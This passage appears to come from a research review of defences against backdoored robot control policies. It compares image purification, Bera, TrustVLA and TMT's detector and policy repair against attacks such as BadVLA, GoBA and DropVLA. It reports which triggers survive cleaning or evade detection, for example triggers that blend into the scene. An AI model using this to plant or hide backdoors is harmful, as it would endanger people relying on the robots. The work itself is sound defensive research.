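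For correctly labelled demonstrations, a defender could skip detection and purify every image. This would be slow, since five passes of 150 steps require 750 runs of the network per image, and one hundred half-minute demonstrations at 30 frames a second contain 90,000 images. Purification could also blur the small details that matter for grasping, so the policy would receive sharper images in use than in training.

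No published study appears to have purified demonstrations containing a hidden trigger, cloned a policy from them, and then presented the trigger to that policy. A first test in the racing game would take few resources.

### Defences on the finished model

Most defences tested on robot models clean the camera image before each action, raise an alarm, or retrain the policy, but they leave the training data unchanged.

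Simple cleaning does little to stop these attacks. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, compressing the camera images reduced the success rate of the attacker's task from 86.4 to 75.2 per cent, and blurring them reduced it to 72.6 per cent. Further training on clean demonstrations left it at 73.4 per cent or more. Compression does not remove the trigger in *State Backdoor* because that trigger is not in the image. After the researchers halved the image quality, 86 per cent of triggered trials still failed.

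*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposed Bera, which looks for image regions that are unusual compared with successful runs and also attract unusual attention in the model's later layers. It blanks out those regions and fills them in from their surroundings. The researchers tested it on real robots, with two models and four tasks, against a checkerboard that covered 10 per cent of the view. They also tested two purifiers that add noise or blur to the whole image and restore it with a diffusion model. The first two columns are averages over all eight combinations of model and task, with 30 trials each. The last column covers only one of the two models.

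| Run-time defence | Normal success | Attack success | Correct action despite trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 93.3% | Not reported |
| ZIP (diffusion) | 66.3% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| SampDetox (diffusion) | 73.8% | 71.3% | 12.5% |
| Bera | 82.9% | 6.7% | 74.2% |

The two diffusion purifiers are the closest thing to a test of image purification on robots, and the results are discouraging. They lowered normal success by 11 to 19 points and usually failed to stop the attack. Even when the attacker's action did not occur, the robot rarely did the right thing. A purifier applied to the training images might do better because it can take longer on each image, but a large, high-contrast trigger would be just as hard to remove. Bera also did less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which suited the scene.

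*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also repairs part of the image. It raises an alarm when the model's internal uncertainty looks abnormal, finds a small region whose removal returns the uncertainty to normal, and fills that region in. It cut attack success, measured as the share of normal task success that the trigger destroys, from 100 per cent to 7.0 per cent for BadVLA and to 2.2 per cent for INFUSE, an attack designed to survive later training on clean data. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack. On a real robot arm with a purple block as the trigger, task successes rose from 1 in 30 to 15 and 24 in 30 on two tasks, compared with 17 and 28 for the same policy without the trigger.

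These results depend on the attack having a compact visual cause. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers that belong naturally to the scene. In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA again detected every BadVLA run but only 18 per cent of GoBA runs, and it raised false alarms in half of the normal runs.

TMT's own detector checks whether the model's inputs, and the way they change from layer to layer, resemble those of normal runs. On unfamiliar tasks it caught 100 per cent of BadVLA runs, 83 per cent of GoBA runs and 74 per cent of runs under DropVLA, which makes the gripper open at the wrong time. False alarm rates ranged from 0 to 9 per cent. However, the part of the detector that matters most on unfamiliar tasks uses an earlier, already flagged run to choose which layer to watch. The defender may therefore have to suffer one attack on a familiar task before the detector can work well on new ones. In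 a real-robot test of GoBA, the detector had perfect results, but so did a much simpler anomaly detector.

TMT also includes a method called purification, which changes the policy rather than the data. It trains a copy of the backdoored policy to give the same action with the trigger present as the original gives without it. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent for the three attacks, while success without it changed by about 2 points at most.

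To train the copy, the defender needs matching images with and without the trigger, so they must know what the trigger is. Anyone who knows the trigger could also repair the dataset directly. In the racing game, for example, they could add the same patch to 5 per cent of the images paired with other actions. This would alter a further 2.7 per cent of the dataset, and the patch would no longer predict the action.
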